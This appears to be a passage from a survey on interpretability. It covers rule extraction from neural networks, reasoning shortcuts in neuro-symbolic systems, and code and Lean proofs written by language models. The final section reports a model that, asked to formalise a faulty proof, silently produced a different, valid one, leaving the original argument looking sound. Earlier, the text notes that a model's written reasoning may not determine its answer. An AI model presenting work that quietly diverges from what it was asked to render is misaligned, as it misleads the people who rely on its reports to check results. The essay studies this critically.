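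Sen and colleagues call differentiable ILP impractical for all but the smallest learning tasks, because the number of candidate programs grows exponentially. Neural logic machines don't need a list of candidates, because training sets the weights of their multilayer perceptrons freely. But those weights don't belong to particular rules, so there are no rules to print out after training.

Without a standard translation into logic, one could list a perceptron's answer for every combination of yes-or-no inputs, but thirty inputs would require over a billion rows. One could also extract rules with TREPAN or an M-of-N method, but would then have to measure how well the rules matched the network. Differentiable ILP avoids that measurement when training converges to a single choice of rules, but it only works on problems small enough to list all the candidate rules.

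### Rounding weights to get rules

*Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (Perreault, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) describes networks with units that behave like "and" and "or". The weights going into an "and" unit lie between −1 and 1. A positive weight is the probability that the unit requires the input to be present, and the size of a negative weight is the probability that it requires the input to be absent. After training, the researchers round these weights to −1, 0 or 1.

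In one example, a unit has weights of 0.80 for "ball", −0.65 for "green" and 0.15 for "heavy". Rounding gives 1, −1 and 0, which means "a ball that is not green". A heavy green ball would activate the unit at 1 − 0.65 = 0.35 before rounding, but not at all afterwards.

With a cut-off of 0.5, the answer is "no" either way. But suppose the network has a second rule that also gives this ball 0.35, and an "or" unit combines the two. Before rounding, the unit outputs 1 − 0.65 × 0.65, or about 0.58, so the network answers "yes". If rounding reduces both rules to 0, the answer becomes "no". Rounding errors too small to change the answer from a single rule can therefore change it when the network combines several.

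To limit the error that rounding adds, Perreault and colleagues round one weight at a time and keep whichever value gives the lower error on the training data. They then retrain the remaining numbers and remove conditions that don't help. The rounding takes most of the computing time.

They compared their network with the Rule-based Representation Learner (RRL), which also uses "and" and "or" units but combines their outputs in a final weighted sum. They measured performance by F1 score, which is 100 for a perfect classifier and lower when there are false alarms or missed cases.

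| Task | Neural logic network: F1 | Rules | RRL: F1 | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe: has x won? | 100 | 8 | 100 | 314 |
| Chess endgame | 99.3 | 9 | 99.5 | 462 |
| Census data | 65.4 | 69 | 80.3 | 2,855 |
| Balance scale | 57.5 | 94 | 73.9 | 692 |

On the first two tasks, short rules lose almost no accuracy. The chess task is Shapiro's rook endgame, for which ID3 had produced trees of about a hundred nodes and Duce had produced 553 rules. Nine rules is a real improvement, but they are wrong on a few positions and still depend on the attributes that Shapiro's experts chose.

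The other two tasks show a steep trade-off. The 69 rules for the census data are inaccurate, and they average more than 22 conditions each, which makes them unreadable. However, the gap in F1 may be misleading. RRL also scores ten points higher on this task than XGBoost, which is surprising because XGBoost is a strong method that isn't designed to be readable. The scores may not have been calculated in the same way.

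The rule for the balance scale is simply to multiply weight by distance on each side and compare the results. The neural logic network can't multiply, so it could represent this rule only by listing all 625 cases, while a language with arithmetic would need just one line. The loss here comes from the rule language, not from the rounding.

Even perfect rules can be less general than they look. In one preliminary run on tic-tac-toe, the network learned that x has won if either diagonal contains no o. This is true of every finished game, because a winning line of o's would cross both diagonals, and in a draw the board is full, so a diagonal without an o would have three x's. But by this rule, x has also won on an empty board. A reader can spot the problem immediately, although no test on finished games would reveal it.

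Perreault and colleagues also extracted four rules that correctly classified all 400 patients in a dataset on chronic kidney disease. One of them was:

```
IF diabetes_mellitus = yes THEN class = ckd
```

According to this rule, everyone with diabetes has chronic kidney disease. Any doctor would know this is false, since many people with diabetes have healthy kidneys. Perreault and colleagues warn that perfect classification of such a small dataset does not prove the rules correct. Like the asthma pattern, the rule fits the records perfectly but would be dangerous to rely on elsewhere. This example is good evidence for the value of readable rules, and the rule came from a neural network trained by gradient descent.

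### Language models with most of their weights removed

The methods so far apply to small networks or to tables of data. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), researchers at OpenAI tried to make language models themselves easier to read. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind most such models, with most of the weights forced to zero. Each unit then has few connections, so a person has fewer paths to follow.

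For each of a set of simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. The circuits in their sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models that predicted text about equally well. When they disabled a circuit and left the rest of the model intact, performance on its task fell sharply, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient. They could make a circuit as accurate as they liked, but only by including more connections.

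*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained one at a time, which was not true of the dense models in the comparison. Nor was it true of the toy network for even numbers, where nobody could say what the 5 stood for.

These circuits are still not rules or programs. The remaining weights stay continuous, so nothing is lost to rounding, but a person has to work out what each circuit does. The main drawback is reduced capability. The 2026 paper reports only that the sparse models retain "some language modeling capability".

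Training a sparse model also does not explain a dense model already in use. The OpenAI researchers therefore trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with "bridges" that translate between the two sets of activations. A computation can start in one model and continue in the other, and these mixed paths were also trained to predict text well. Researchers could then study the sparse model to learn about the dense one, but they would have to check that both do the task in the same way.

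### From small tasks to large language models

The small examples show that some neural networks can be turned into readable text. MIPS produced exact programs from networks that could store their knowledge in any form, and nobody had to write candidate rules first. This is stronger evidence than differentiable ILP or neural logic networks provide, because those methods restrict the network so that it yields rules.

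But researchers chose tasks that suited these methods. The inputs to MIPS were bits and whole numbers, a short program existed for each task, and its networks made no mistakes. None of these conditions holds for predicting the next word of ordinary text. A language model also has to store a vast number of facts and exceptions. Unless that knowledge can be stated briefly, a complete program would be long even with better extraction methods.

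It may be possible to extract a program for one narrow skill, such as adding two-digit numbers, but even a high-fidelity program could be misleading. A program containing only `x + y` would match Claude 3.5 Haiku on every sum the model gets right without describing how the model adds.

The methods look most useful for models that, like the one for pneumonia, use a limited number of recorded facts about each patient. A hospital could train a neural logic network on these facts, read its rules and compare its accuracy with that of a less readable model. If the hospital instead applied a language model to doctors' notes, rules extracted from it might describe only some of its decisions well.

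## Whether the symbols in hybrid systems keep their intended meaning

People write the rules for hybrid systems like *DeepProbLog*, so nobody has to extract them from a network. But a reader can't tell from those rules whether the network applies a symbol such as *pedestrian* to pedestrians, and training may not ensure that it does.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on this problem. In the systems it covers, a neural network called the concept extractor takes an input, such as a camera image, and outputs concepts. Fixed rules then derive the answer from the concepts. Training usually corrects only the answer, because paying people to label every concept in every image is expensive.

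Their main example is a driving system with one rule: stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and otherwise go. There are four possible situations, and the network can get the right answer in most of them in several ways:

| Situation | Right answer | Concepts that lead to it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | go | neither |
| Red light only | stop | pedestrian, red light, or both |
| Pedestrian only | stop | pedestrian, red light, or both |
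| Both | stop | pedestrian, red light, or both |

If the network can learn any mapping from situations to concepts, 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings give the right answer every time. One is the intended mapping, and the other 26 are reasoning shortcuts. One shortcut swaps the two concepts. Another outputs "red light" whenever the car has to stop, so the system has no working pedestrian detector. More training images of these four situations would not help, because all 27 mappings already fit them.

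The ambiguity disappears if each concept has its own input. Suppose one network sees only the traffic light and another sees only the road. The road network must output "no pedestrian" for an empty road, or the car would stop when nothing is in the way. It must output "pedestrian" when someone is crossing and the light isn't red, because nothing else could make the car stop. The same reasoning applies to the traffic-light network, so only the intended mapping remains.

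This solution depends on the training images. If pedestrians appeared only with red lights, the road network could always output "no pedestrian" without causing an error. The solution also requires separating the inputs. Marconato and colleagues note that for real driving images this takes either hand-drawn boxes around the objects, which are rarely available, or an object detector, which makes its own mistakes.

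Under some rules, symbols can lose their intended meaning even when a network processes each input separately. Suppose a system must determine whether two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, are different. If its network processes the digits one at a time but classifies every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0, the system's answer is still always correct.

### Reusing the concepts under another rule

A shortcut does no harm if people only need the right answer in familiar situations, but it can cause harm when they rely on the concepts themselves. Marconato and colleagues imagine using the trained network in an ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. If the network outputs "red light" for a pedestrian during an emergency, the ambulance will follow the new rule and keep going.

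This outcome is common among the 27 mappings. A mapping is safe only if the network's output includes "pedestrian" both for a pedestrian alone and for a pedestrian with a red light. Two of the three possible outputs include it in each case, which leaves 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 safe mappings. The other 15 would send the ambulance towards a pedestrian in at least one situation, although all of them drove the ordinary car perfectly.

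The system's explanations can also be wrong. If someone asks why the ordinary car stopped for a pedestrian, the system may cite a red light. This accurately describes how the rules reached their answer, even though there was no red light on the street.

A formal proof can mislead in the same way. One can prove that the ordinary system always stops when the symbol *pedestrian* is true. The proof is valid for all 27 mappings, including those in which the symbol is never true, so an inspector would learn almost nothing from it about whether the car stops for people.

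### How many shortcuts a task allows

Marconato and colleagues describe a shortcut as a mapping α from the concepts that are really present, g, to the concepts that the network outputs. If β stands for the rules, the number of shortcuts is

Σ_α 1[β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data] − 1

The sum runs over every mapping the network could learn. Each term equals 1 if its mapping always leads to the right answer and 0 otherwise. Subtracting 1 removes the intended mapping from the count. The formula assumes that each image determines which concepts are present, and that those concepts determine the answer.

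When every combination of concepts occurs in training and the network can learn any mapping, each group of M combinations with the same answer multiplies the number of mappings that produce correct answers by Mᴹ. All but one of these mappings are shortcuts. In the driving example, one combination leads to "go" and three lead to "stop", so there are 1¹ × 3³ − 1 = 26 shortcuts. If the example also includes a green light as a third concept, and the car may go only when the light is green and there is no pedestrian or red light, seven of the eight combinations lead to "stop". The number of shortcuts then rises to 7⁷ − 1 = 823,542.

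If the rules give the same answer for different concepts and the network is flexible enough to exploit this, the answers cannot identify the concepts, even with unlimited data. A different way of combining networks with logic would not help, because the designs in the review all apply the rules in the same way once the concepts are certain, so they share the same shortcuts. Another theorem in the review shows that a flexible network can have no error on the answers and unlimited error on the concepts, unless each answer that occurs in training corresponds to a single combination of concepts.

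The formula counts only deterministic shortcuts, which always give the same concepts for the same situation. A network can also learn mixed shortcuts, which split probability between concepts, for example by giving "pedestrian" and "red light" one half each. For many systems, including those based on probabilistic logic such as DeepProbLog, if there are no deterministic shortcuts, there are no mixed ones either. In that case, a network that predicts the answers as well as possible must have learned the intended concepts. However, real training uses limited data and may stop before reaching the best solution.

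A guarantee also exists for limited data, but it covers a narrower case. The same network must read each object separately, and when all the objects have the same value, the rules must give a different answer for each value. Adding two digits qualifies because 3 + 3 and 4 + 4 have different sums, but deciding whether two digits differ does not, because the answer is "no" for any repeated digit. For two digits, the number of examples needed for the guarantee grows at least as fast as the inverse square of the permitted error, so cutting that error to a tenth takes at least about a hundred times as many examples.

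This explains why the digit-adding program in *DeepProbLog* can learn the digits from their sums alone, if the training pairs are varied enough. With only two training examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, a network could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 removes the ambiguity. Since 5 + 5 = 10, the network must read 5 correctly. That fixes 4 and 3, and 3 fixes 2.

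### Shortcuts as symmetries

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) treats reasoning shortcuts as a symmetry problem. If swapping some of the labels breaks no constraint, the constraints can't determine which label belongs where.

In one example, a network has to assign the labels 0, 1, 2 and 3 to four kinds of image, using each label once. The labels of the first and fourth kinds must add up to 3, and so must those of the second and third. The first pair can take either 0 and 3 or 1 and 2, and each pair can go in either order, which allows 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 labellings. Giving the network the label of the first kind leaves two possibilities, and also giving it the label of the second leaves one.

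The two constraints here have no image in common, but Takemura and colleagues show that the problem can remain even when all the images are linked. Their counterexample has the same structure as a simple traffic light that goes from green to amber to red and back to green. A system given only this order could label green "amber", amber "red" and red "green", and every transition would still obey the constraints. Exchanging just two of the names would violate the constraints, so a check limited to such swaps would miss the problem.

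Deciding whether a set of constraints allows any shortcut is as hard in the worst case as proving that a logical formula has no solution, and counting the shortcuts is #P-complete. In practice, the researchers' program searched for up to 10,000 shortcuts on each of eight benchmarks in about half a second or less. They then tried to remove the shortcuts by adding constraints, each of which fixed the meaning of one network output. These are four of the results, without the requirement that every label be used once:

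| Task | Network outputs | Shortcuts found | Constraints added |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half (adding digits from 0 to 4) | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd (adding digits from 0 to 9) | 10 | 35 | 2 |
| Kandinsky (patterns of coloured shapes) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 8 |
| BDD-OIA (driving images) | 21 | at least 10,000 | 21 |

For the digit tasks, arithmetic determines most of the symbols' meanings, and a person has to supply only one or two. For the shapes and the driving images, the program added as many constraints as there were outputs, so someone had to specify the whole intended mapping and the rules contributed nothing to it. The rules may contribute more with a full training set, because the researchers derived the constraints for these two tasks from a few made-up samples.

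The repair failed completely on another driving benchmark with 21 outputs. This is puzzling because fixing the meaning of every output should leave nothing ambiguous.

### Recovering the meanings after training

If the network has only mixed up the names, one could leave its concepts unconstrained during training and rename them afterwards. Some researchers have done this by comparing the network's outputs with labelled examples. Marconato and colleagues conclude that renaming mostly fails as a general method.

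Translating a network's symbols into their intended meanings works only if the network has learned the right concepts under the wrong names. The concepts may be in a different order, and each may use different values for the same things, as long as the translation is one-to-one. A network that distinguishes every digit but calls 4 "8" and 8 "4" meets this condition. If a network outputs "6" for two different digits, it fails the condition, because the output doesn't show which of the two was in the image. Theoretical work on hidden variables suggests that a network is unlikely to meet the condition by chance.

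In the driving example, renaming can repair only one of the 26 shortcuts, the one that swaps the two concepts throughout. Of the 27 successful mappings, 21 give the same output for at least two different situations, so they lose information about the scene. The other six keep all four situations distinct. They are the intended mapping, the full swap, and four that mix up whole combinations, for example by outputting "both" for a red light alone and "red light" when both are present.

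In this case, a four-row table could translate each combination of outputs into the real situation, but a table for 21 yes-or-no concepts would need more than two million rows. Filling in the table would also require labelled examples of each combination.

Renaming is more promising if training discourages the network from merging concepts. Marconato and colleagues suggest several ways, such as requiring the network to reconstruct the image from its concepts or rewarding it for using a wide range of concept values. These methods make it more likely that someone can recover the concepts' intended meanings later, but they don't give the concepts those meanings.

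### Labels, extra rules and extra tasks

The most direct remedy is to label some concepts during training. In the driving example, labelling images of a pedestrian without a red light reduces the 27 mappings to 9. Adding labelled images of only a red light leaves 3, and adding labelled images of both leaves 1. A flexible network could fit the labels for some combinations and still use a shortcut for the rest, so in the worst case people have to label every combination. A large pretrained model could supply the labels with less human work, but Marconato and colleagues warn that such models sometimes get even basic visual concepts wrong.

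Adding rules can help even without labels. For example, a rule could forbid a light from being red and green at once. A network that outputs "red light" when someone crosses in front of a green light would then break the rule. This works only if the training data include such scenes and the network recognises green lights correctly. Some rules also can't be extended. The rules of arithmetic, for example, can't be changed to help a network learn digits.

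Another approach is to train on several tasks that use the same concepts. If the driving network had to satisfy both the ordinary rule and the ambulance rule, only 4 of the 27 mappings would remain. The three unintended ones can be wrong about the traffic light only when there is also a pedestrian, and then the error doesn't change what either vehicle does.

An extra task can rule out fewer unintended readings than it seems to. Marconato and colleagues return to the examples 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, add the products, 20 and 6, and write that only the intended reading of the digits now fits. But a network could still read 4 as 5 and 5 as 4, because swapping two digits changes neither their sum nor their product. Also asking whether the first digit is greater than the second would leave only the intended reading. The product is still needed, because with just the sum and the comparison, a network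 could read 4 and 5 as 3 and 6, and 3 and 2 as 4 and 1.

### Anchoring concepts to a few examples

Labelled examples go further if the network has to compare new images with them. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, do this with *prototypes*. Their network turns each image into a point in a space with many dimensions, and the prototype of a concept is the average of the points for its labelled examples. The probability of concept c for an image at point z is

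p(c) = exp(−d(z,c)²) / Σ_k exp(−d(z,k)²)

where d(z,c) is the distance from z to the prototype of c and the sum covers all the competing concepts. Suppose an image of a handwritten digit has squared distances of 1, 2 and 4 from the prototypes of 4, 9 and 7, and these are the only candidates. The probabilities are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. Training then moves the points to satisfy the rules, but an image that looks like the labelled 4 will tend to stay near it.

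They tested the method on MNIST-EvenOdd, which gives only the sums of certain pairs of digits and so allows many shortcuts. If 0 appeared only with 6 and 2 only with 8, a network could read the first pair as two 3s and the second as two 5s. The table shows the F1 score (%) for recognising the digits in three kinds of hybrid system: DeepProbLog; semantic loss, which penalises breaking the rules during training; and logic tensor networks, which use degrees of truth.

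| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Reconstructing the image | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Rewarding varied concept values | 1 | 1 | 55 |
| Labels for every 4 and 9 | 1 | 22 | 12 |
| All three of these | 98 | 35 | 95 |
| Prototypes with one labelled image per digit | 96 | 98 | 95 |

The systems in the top row had explicit, correct rules for addition, yet their digit symbols had almost none of their intended meaning. With prototypes, ten labelled images were enough to fix this in all three systems. The prototypes themselves made a large difference. Pretraining DeepProbLog's network on the labelled images and more than 150 altered copies of them, instead of using prototypes, raised the score to only 55%.

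Labelling every 4 and 9 did little on its own, although Takemura and colleagues needed to fix the meanings of only two digits to remove all the shortcuts they found for this task. These results don't necessarily conflict, because 4 and 9 may not be the two digits whose meanings determine the others, and training may fail to find the intended mapping even when it is the only perfect one.

On a task with coloured shapes, prototypes raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 25% to 94%. Pretraining on labelled images and altered copies of them reached 91%, so most of the benefit came from having labels at all. The labels also had to cover every concept, since the score fell to 65% when one concept had no examples and to 42% when two had none.

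The results on real driving images are much weaker. Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled 126 images from BDD-OIA for 21 concepts each, or 2,646 yes-or-no labels in total. The concept score rose from 8% to 16%, a difference about the size of the variation between runs. The network used a wider range of concept combinations than before, so it merged fewer of them, but most of its concepts were still wrong, and explanations built on them would not be trustworthy. Andolfi and Giunchiglia present this as a significant improvement, but the baseline was very poor.

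Marconato and colleagues list four other remedies that researchers have tried on this benchmark, including concept labels and prototypes, and none removed all the shortcuts. They found no tests of most remaining remedies on these images. So although the driving example is easy to repair on paper, where it has only two concepts and four situations, the real task it represents remains unsolved.

### Systems that signal doubt

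Without enough labels, a system can at least indicate which concepts are doubtful. Ordinary hybrid systems don't do this, because they tend to be very confident about badly learned concepts. Marconato and colleagues describe a method called *bears*, which trains several concept extractors and encourages them to find different shortcuts. One might output "red light" for pedestrians, while another outputs "pedestrian" for red lights. Both would recognise green lights correctly, because the rules allow only one interpretation of those. Averaging their outputs therefore gives a confident answer about green lights and an uncertain one about pedestrians.

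Averaging each concept separately can distort the prediction. Suppose one extractor outputs only "pedestrian" for an image and another outputs only "red light". Both outputs lead to "stop". After averaging, however, each concept has a probability of 0.5, and a system that treats them as independent will calculate a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 that neither is present. It will then give "go" a 25% chance. To avoid this, the system has to average whole combinations of concepts.

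This approach requires training several networks, though Marconato and colleagues report that five to ten have been enough in practice. The uncertainty also helps people decide which images to label, so they can focus on pedestrians and ignore green lights. But agreement between extractors does not prove that a concept is right, because they may all have learned the same shortcut.

### Concept bottleneck models and leakage

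Concept bottleneck models deal with the problem by training on labelled concepts from the start. A network predicts concepts that people have chosen, such as "fever" or "cough", and a simple final layer, often a weighted sum, predicts the answer from them. Marra and colleagues point out that this requires a suitable vocabulary and, in most cases, labels for every concept, so it gives up the main saving of systems that learn from answers alone. Some newer versions take the concept labels from pretrained language and vision models, and may reproduce those models' mistakes.

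Even correctly labelled concepts may not mean only what they say. The network usually outputs a score between 0 and 1 for each concept, and the exact score can carry information that the concept's name does not mention. Researchers call this *leakage*. Here is an invented example of a hospital model that should admit patients with a fever if they are over 65. Its designers included "fever" as a concept but forgot age:

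| Patient | Score for "fever" | Score rounded | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever, over 65 | 0.9 | 1 | admit |
| Fever, 65 or under | 0.7 | 1 | send home |
| No fever, over 65 | 0.3 | 0 | send home |
| No fever, 65 or under | 0.1 | 0 | send home |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the model recognises fever perfectly. But training also rewarded it for predicting the admission decision, so its fever score also reflects the patient's age. The final layer admits anyone with a score above 0.8, which means it admits older patients with a fever. A doctor reading this rule would wrongly think it admits patients who almost certainly have a fever, whatever their age.

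Leakage also makes it risky to correct the model. Suppose a doctor sees a fever score of 0.7 for a 30-year-old who definitely has one, and raises it to 1. The new score is correct, but the model will now admit the patient as if he were over 65.

One remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before it reaches the final layer. Both groups with a fever then get the same score, so the model has to treat them alike. If the four groups are equally large, its accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. This drop shows that "fever" alone wasn't enough for the decision. The designers could then add age as a separate concept, which would restore the accuracy and show readers what the decision depends on. Rounding isn't a complete solution, since a network trained on the decision as well as the concepts could still pass on some extra information through a pattern of errors in a few concepts.

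Labels for the concepts also don't guarantee that a system will learn the right rules in its final layer. Marconato and colleagues use the term *joint reasoning shortcut* for cases where the answers are right but the concepts, the rules or both are wrong. In their example, a model has to decide whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training pairs are even with even, odd with odd, and odd followed by even, but never even followed by odd. A model that correctly represents odd digits as 1 and even digits as 0 can subtract the second number from the first and get 0, 0 and 1, the right answers for all three kinds of pair. For an even digit followed by an odd one, the same rule gives −1 instead of 1. The labels made the concepts accurate, so the mistake is in the rule, where a reader could find it.

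## Code, proofs and reasoning text written by language models

A large language model stores what it has learned in billions of weights, but much of what people ask it to write is symbolic, such as programs, formal proofs and step-by-step arguments. It can write these faster than anyone can read them. Such text is most useful to an inspector if it determines the result she cares about. A program determines what a computer does when it runs, but the reasoning a model writes before giving an answer may not determine that answer.

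### Searching for programs with a language model

In 2023, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues introduced FunSearch in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. One of their problems concerned cap sets. A cap set is a collection of lists of n digits, each digit being 0, 1 or 2, that contains no line. Three different lists form a line if, in every position, their digits are either all the same or all different. With two digits, 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set, but adding 22 would complete a line with 00 and 11.

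People wrote most of the program. It goes through the lists in order of priority and keeps each one that doesn't complete a line with two it has already kept. The language model wrote only the function that sets the priorities, in a repeated cycle:

1. FunSearch puts some of the best functions so far into a prompt.
2. The language model writes a new version.
3. A computer runs the program with the new function and counts how many lists it keeps.
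4. FunSearch stores the function with its score, unless it failed to run properly.

The priorities affect how many lists the program keeps. If every list has the same priority and the program goes through them in numerical order, it keeps exactly the lists made of 0s and 1s, which for eight digits is 2⁸ = 256 lists. FunSearch found a priority function that gave 512, while the largest previously known cap set had 496.

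The researchers also learned something by reading a program for a related problem. It built an "admissible set", a set of lists that mathematicians use as a building block for cap sets with very many digits. From the code, the researchers noticed that the twelve positions in each list fell into four groups of three, and that rotating the entries within any group, so that abc became bca, left the set unchanged. Nobody had told FunSearch to look for this symmetry. The researchers then searched only among sets that had it, which left far fewer possibilities, and found a larger building block. This slightly raised the best known lower bound on the growth rate of the largest cap sets, from 2.2180ⁿ to 2.2202ⁿ.

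Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) applies the same cycle to whole programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which uses it to speed up calculations on encrypted data, explains that people supply instructions, a first program and an evaluator that scores each new one. Open-source systems such as OpenEvolve and *CodeEvolve* (2025) work similarly. In all of them, the language model proposes changes and an ordinary program selects which ones to keep. That selection rewards performance. AlphaEvolve can take a program's length into account, but it does so to keep the programs varied, which doesn't necessarily favour short, readable ones.

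How much a reader learns from a program also depends on what the program does. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) mostly used AlphaEvolve to write programs that search for a mathematical object, rather than programs that construct it. Suppose such a program finds a large grid of 0s and 1s that avoids some forbidden pattern. Anyone can check the grid and see from the code how the search found it, but the code may not show why a grid that large is possible. A program that built the grid by a rule might have shown why.

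In either case, the text that people read is the text that runs, apart from the comments. Here is an invented fragment of a medical program:

```
# Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous
if asthma: risk = risk - 0.1
```

The first line is a comment, which the computer ignores. A doctor who trusted it would think the program treated asthma as a danger, but the second line lowers the risk. Language models write a lot of comments, so a reader has to check them against the code. A reader who does this doesn't need to know how the network arrived at the program. The network's weights may explain why it proposed this line instead of another, but they don't affect what the program does once it is written.

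### Proofs that a computer has checked

Lean is a programming language in which people can write mathematical proofs that a computer checks. This short Lean proof shows that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_sum (a b : ℕ)
    (ha : ∃ m, a = 2*m) (hb : ∃ n, b = 2*n) :
    ∃ k, a + b = 2*k := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by omega⟩
```

The first three lines are the theorem's statement that if *a* and *b* are each twice some number, then *a* + *b* is too. The rest is the proof. Its one idea is in the last line, which gives m + n as the number to double, and *omega* is an automatic procedure that does the remaining arithmetic. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can read the statement and have Lean check the proof, but someone who wants to know why it is true has to find m + n in the proof.

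Finding the idea in a six-line proof is easy, but language models now write proofs in which nobody has found the ideas. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems, and most took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation each. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version; for the rest, a reader has only the manuscript.

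Mathematicians who tried to read the manuscripts often got little from them. ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague of the writer who looked up one of his favourite problems and found the paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". According to 72news.ru (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, a result proving a special case of the Hodge conjecture spared the number theorist Dongryul Kim some technical difficulties in his own work, but he did not know whether anyone yet understood the proof. Nobody had finished verifying it either. A mathematician can use a theorem without following its proof, much as a programmer uses a library, but it then matters more that someone has checked the proof.

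### Trusting a proof without understanding it

The clearest case came six weeks later, on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, and a person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need more than a year and a half to finish it.

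The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, declared full confidence in the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds:

- experts had already written and vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib;
- dozens of people had compiled the code without errors;
- two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement;
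- several independent checkers accepted the proof.

Only the first of these needed a person to understand any mathematics, and that person had to understand only the statement. The case for believing the result depends on the statement and the checkers, as with the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples. The checkers are programs too, and Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls a spike in bugs found in them during 2026, when AI models became good at finding bugs. He responded by writing a checker that has a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. The Lean and Mathlib communities used it along with the others. A mistake that got past all of them is possible but seems very unlikely.

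Alpöge does not claim to understand everything in the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". The Lean and Mathlib communities also look forward to work explaining the proof's new ideas. So far, people have learned that the hypothesis is true, as most mathematicians already expected, but very little about why.

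This is not enough for some mathematicians. Benjamin Friedman, in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He would not say that he *knows* a result until he had studied the proof and convinced himself. DeMillo and Lipton have argued since 1979 that a theorem becomes part of mathematics only after people have read it, criticised it, generalised it and absorbed it into their work. By that standard, they write in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), hundreds of unread manuscripts are "dead logical artifacts" that use up the attention mathematicians need for this process.

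The Riemann proof is a problem for their view of trust, because people accepted it in a day without any of that process. But the result was unusually easy to accept, since Mathlib already contained a statement that experts agreed on. A new theorem may depend on new definitions, which someone has to read to know what Lean has proved. Their argument about understanding is much stronger, because no number of checkers could have found the equivalent of m + n in 17 million lines and identified it as the idea a mathematician needed to see.

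People may still come to understand these proofs later. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, hopes that research on how people understand software can help. For his doctorate in the 1980s, he recorded programmers thinking aloud as they maintained code. Language models may help too. A commentator quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) expects people to eventually produce enlightening versions of the October proofs, and mentions that someone had already gotten a better-written version of one paper by asking Claude.

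### When the readable proof is not the checked proof

However, a clearer version is a new text that Lean has not checked, and it can differ greatly in length from the text that Lean checks. People read Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, while the computer checks Claude's Lean version, which takes 13 million lines, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*.

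Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how the two can come apart. One of their examples is a proof that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. The theorem is true, but they gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof, which factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This can't be right, because at x = 0 it gives −1 and the correct value is 1. They asked the model to write this argument in Lean. The model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted it might conclude that the original argument was sound.

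They found similar differences in OpenAI's announced solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The paper and the Lean code both bound the solution of an auxiliary equation, N⁻¹F, in terms of its input, F:

- the paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- the Lean code: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K‖F‖ₘ₊₅

The subscripts count the derivatives each side has to control. The Lean version proves a weaker result because it needs one more derivative of F. It needs the extra derivative because the two proofs sum different series, one with terms that shrink like 1/k³ and the other like 1/k⁴. Both series converge, so the difference does not suggest a mistake, but Lean has not checked the bound in the paper. Elsewhere, the code proves a different bound by a different argument.

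Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and that OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem can be true and the code valid even if the paper that people study contains an error. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem. They could still compare this paper with its code, because the result concerns the worst case, but it is a good reason not to expect a program that could certify every such translation.

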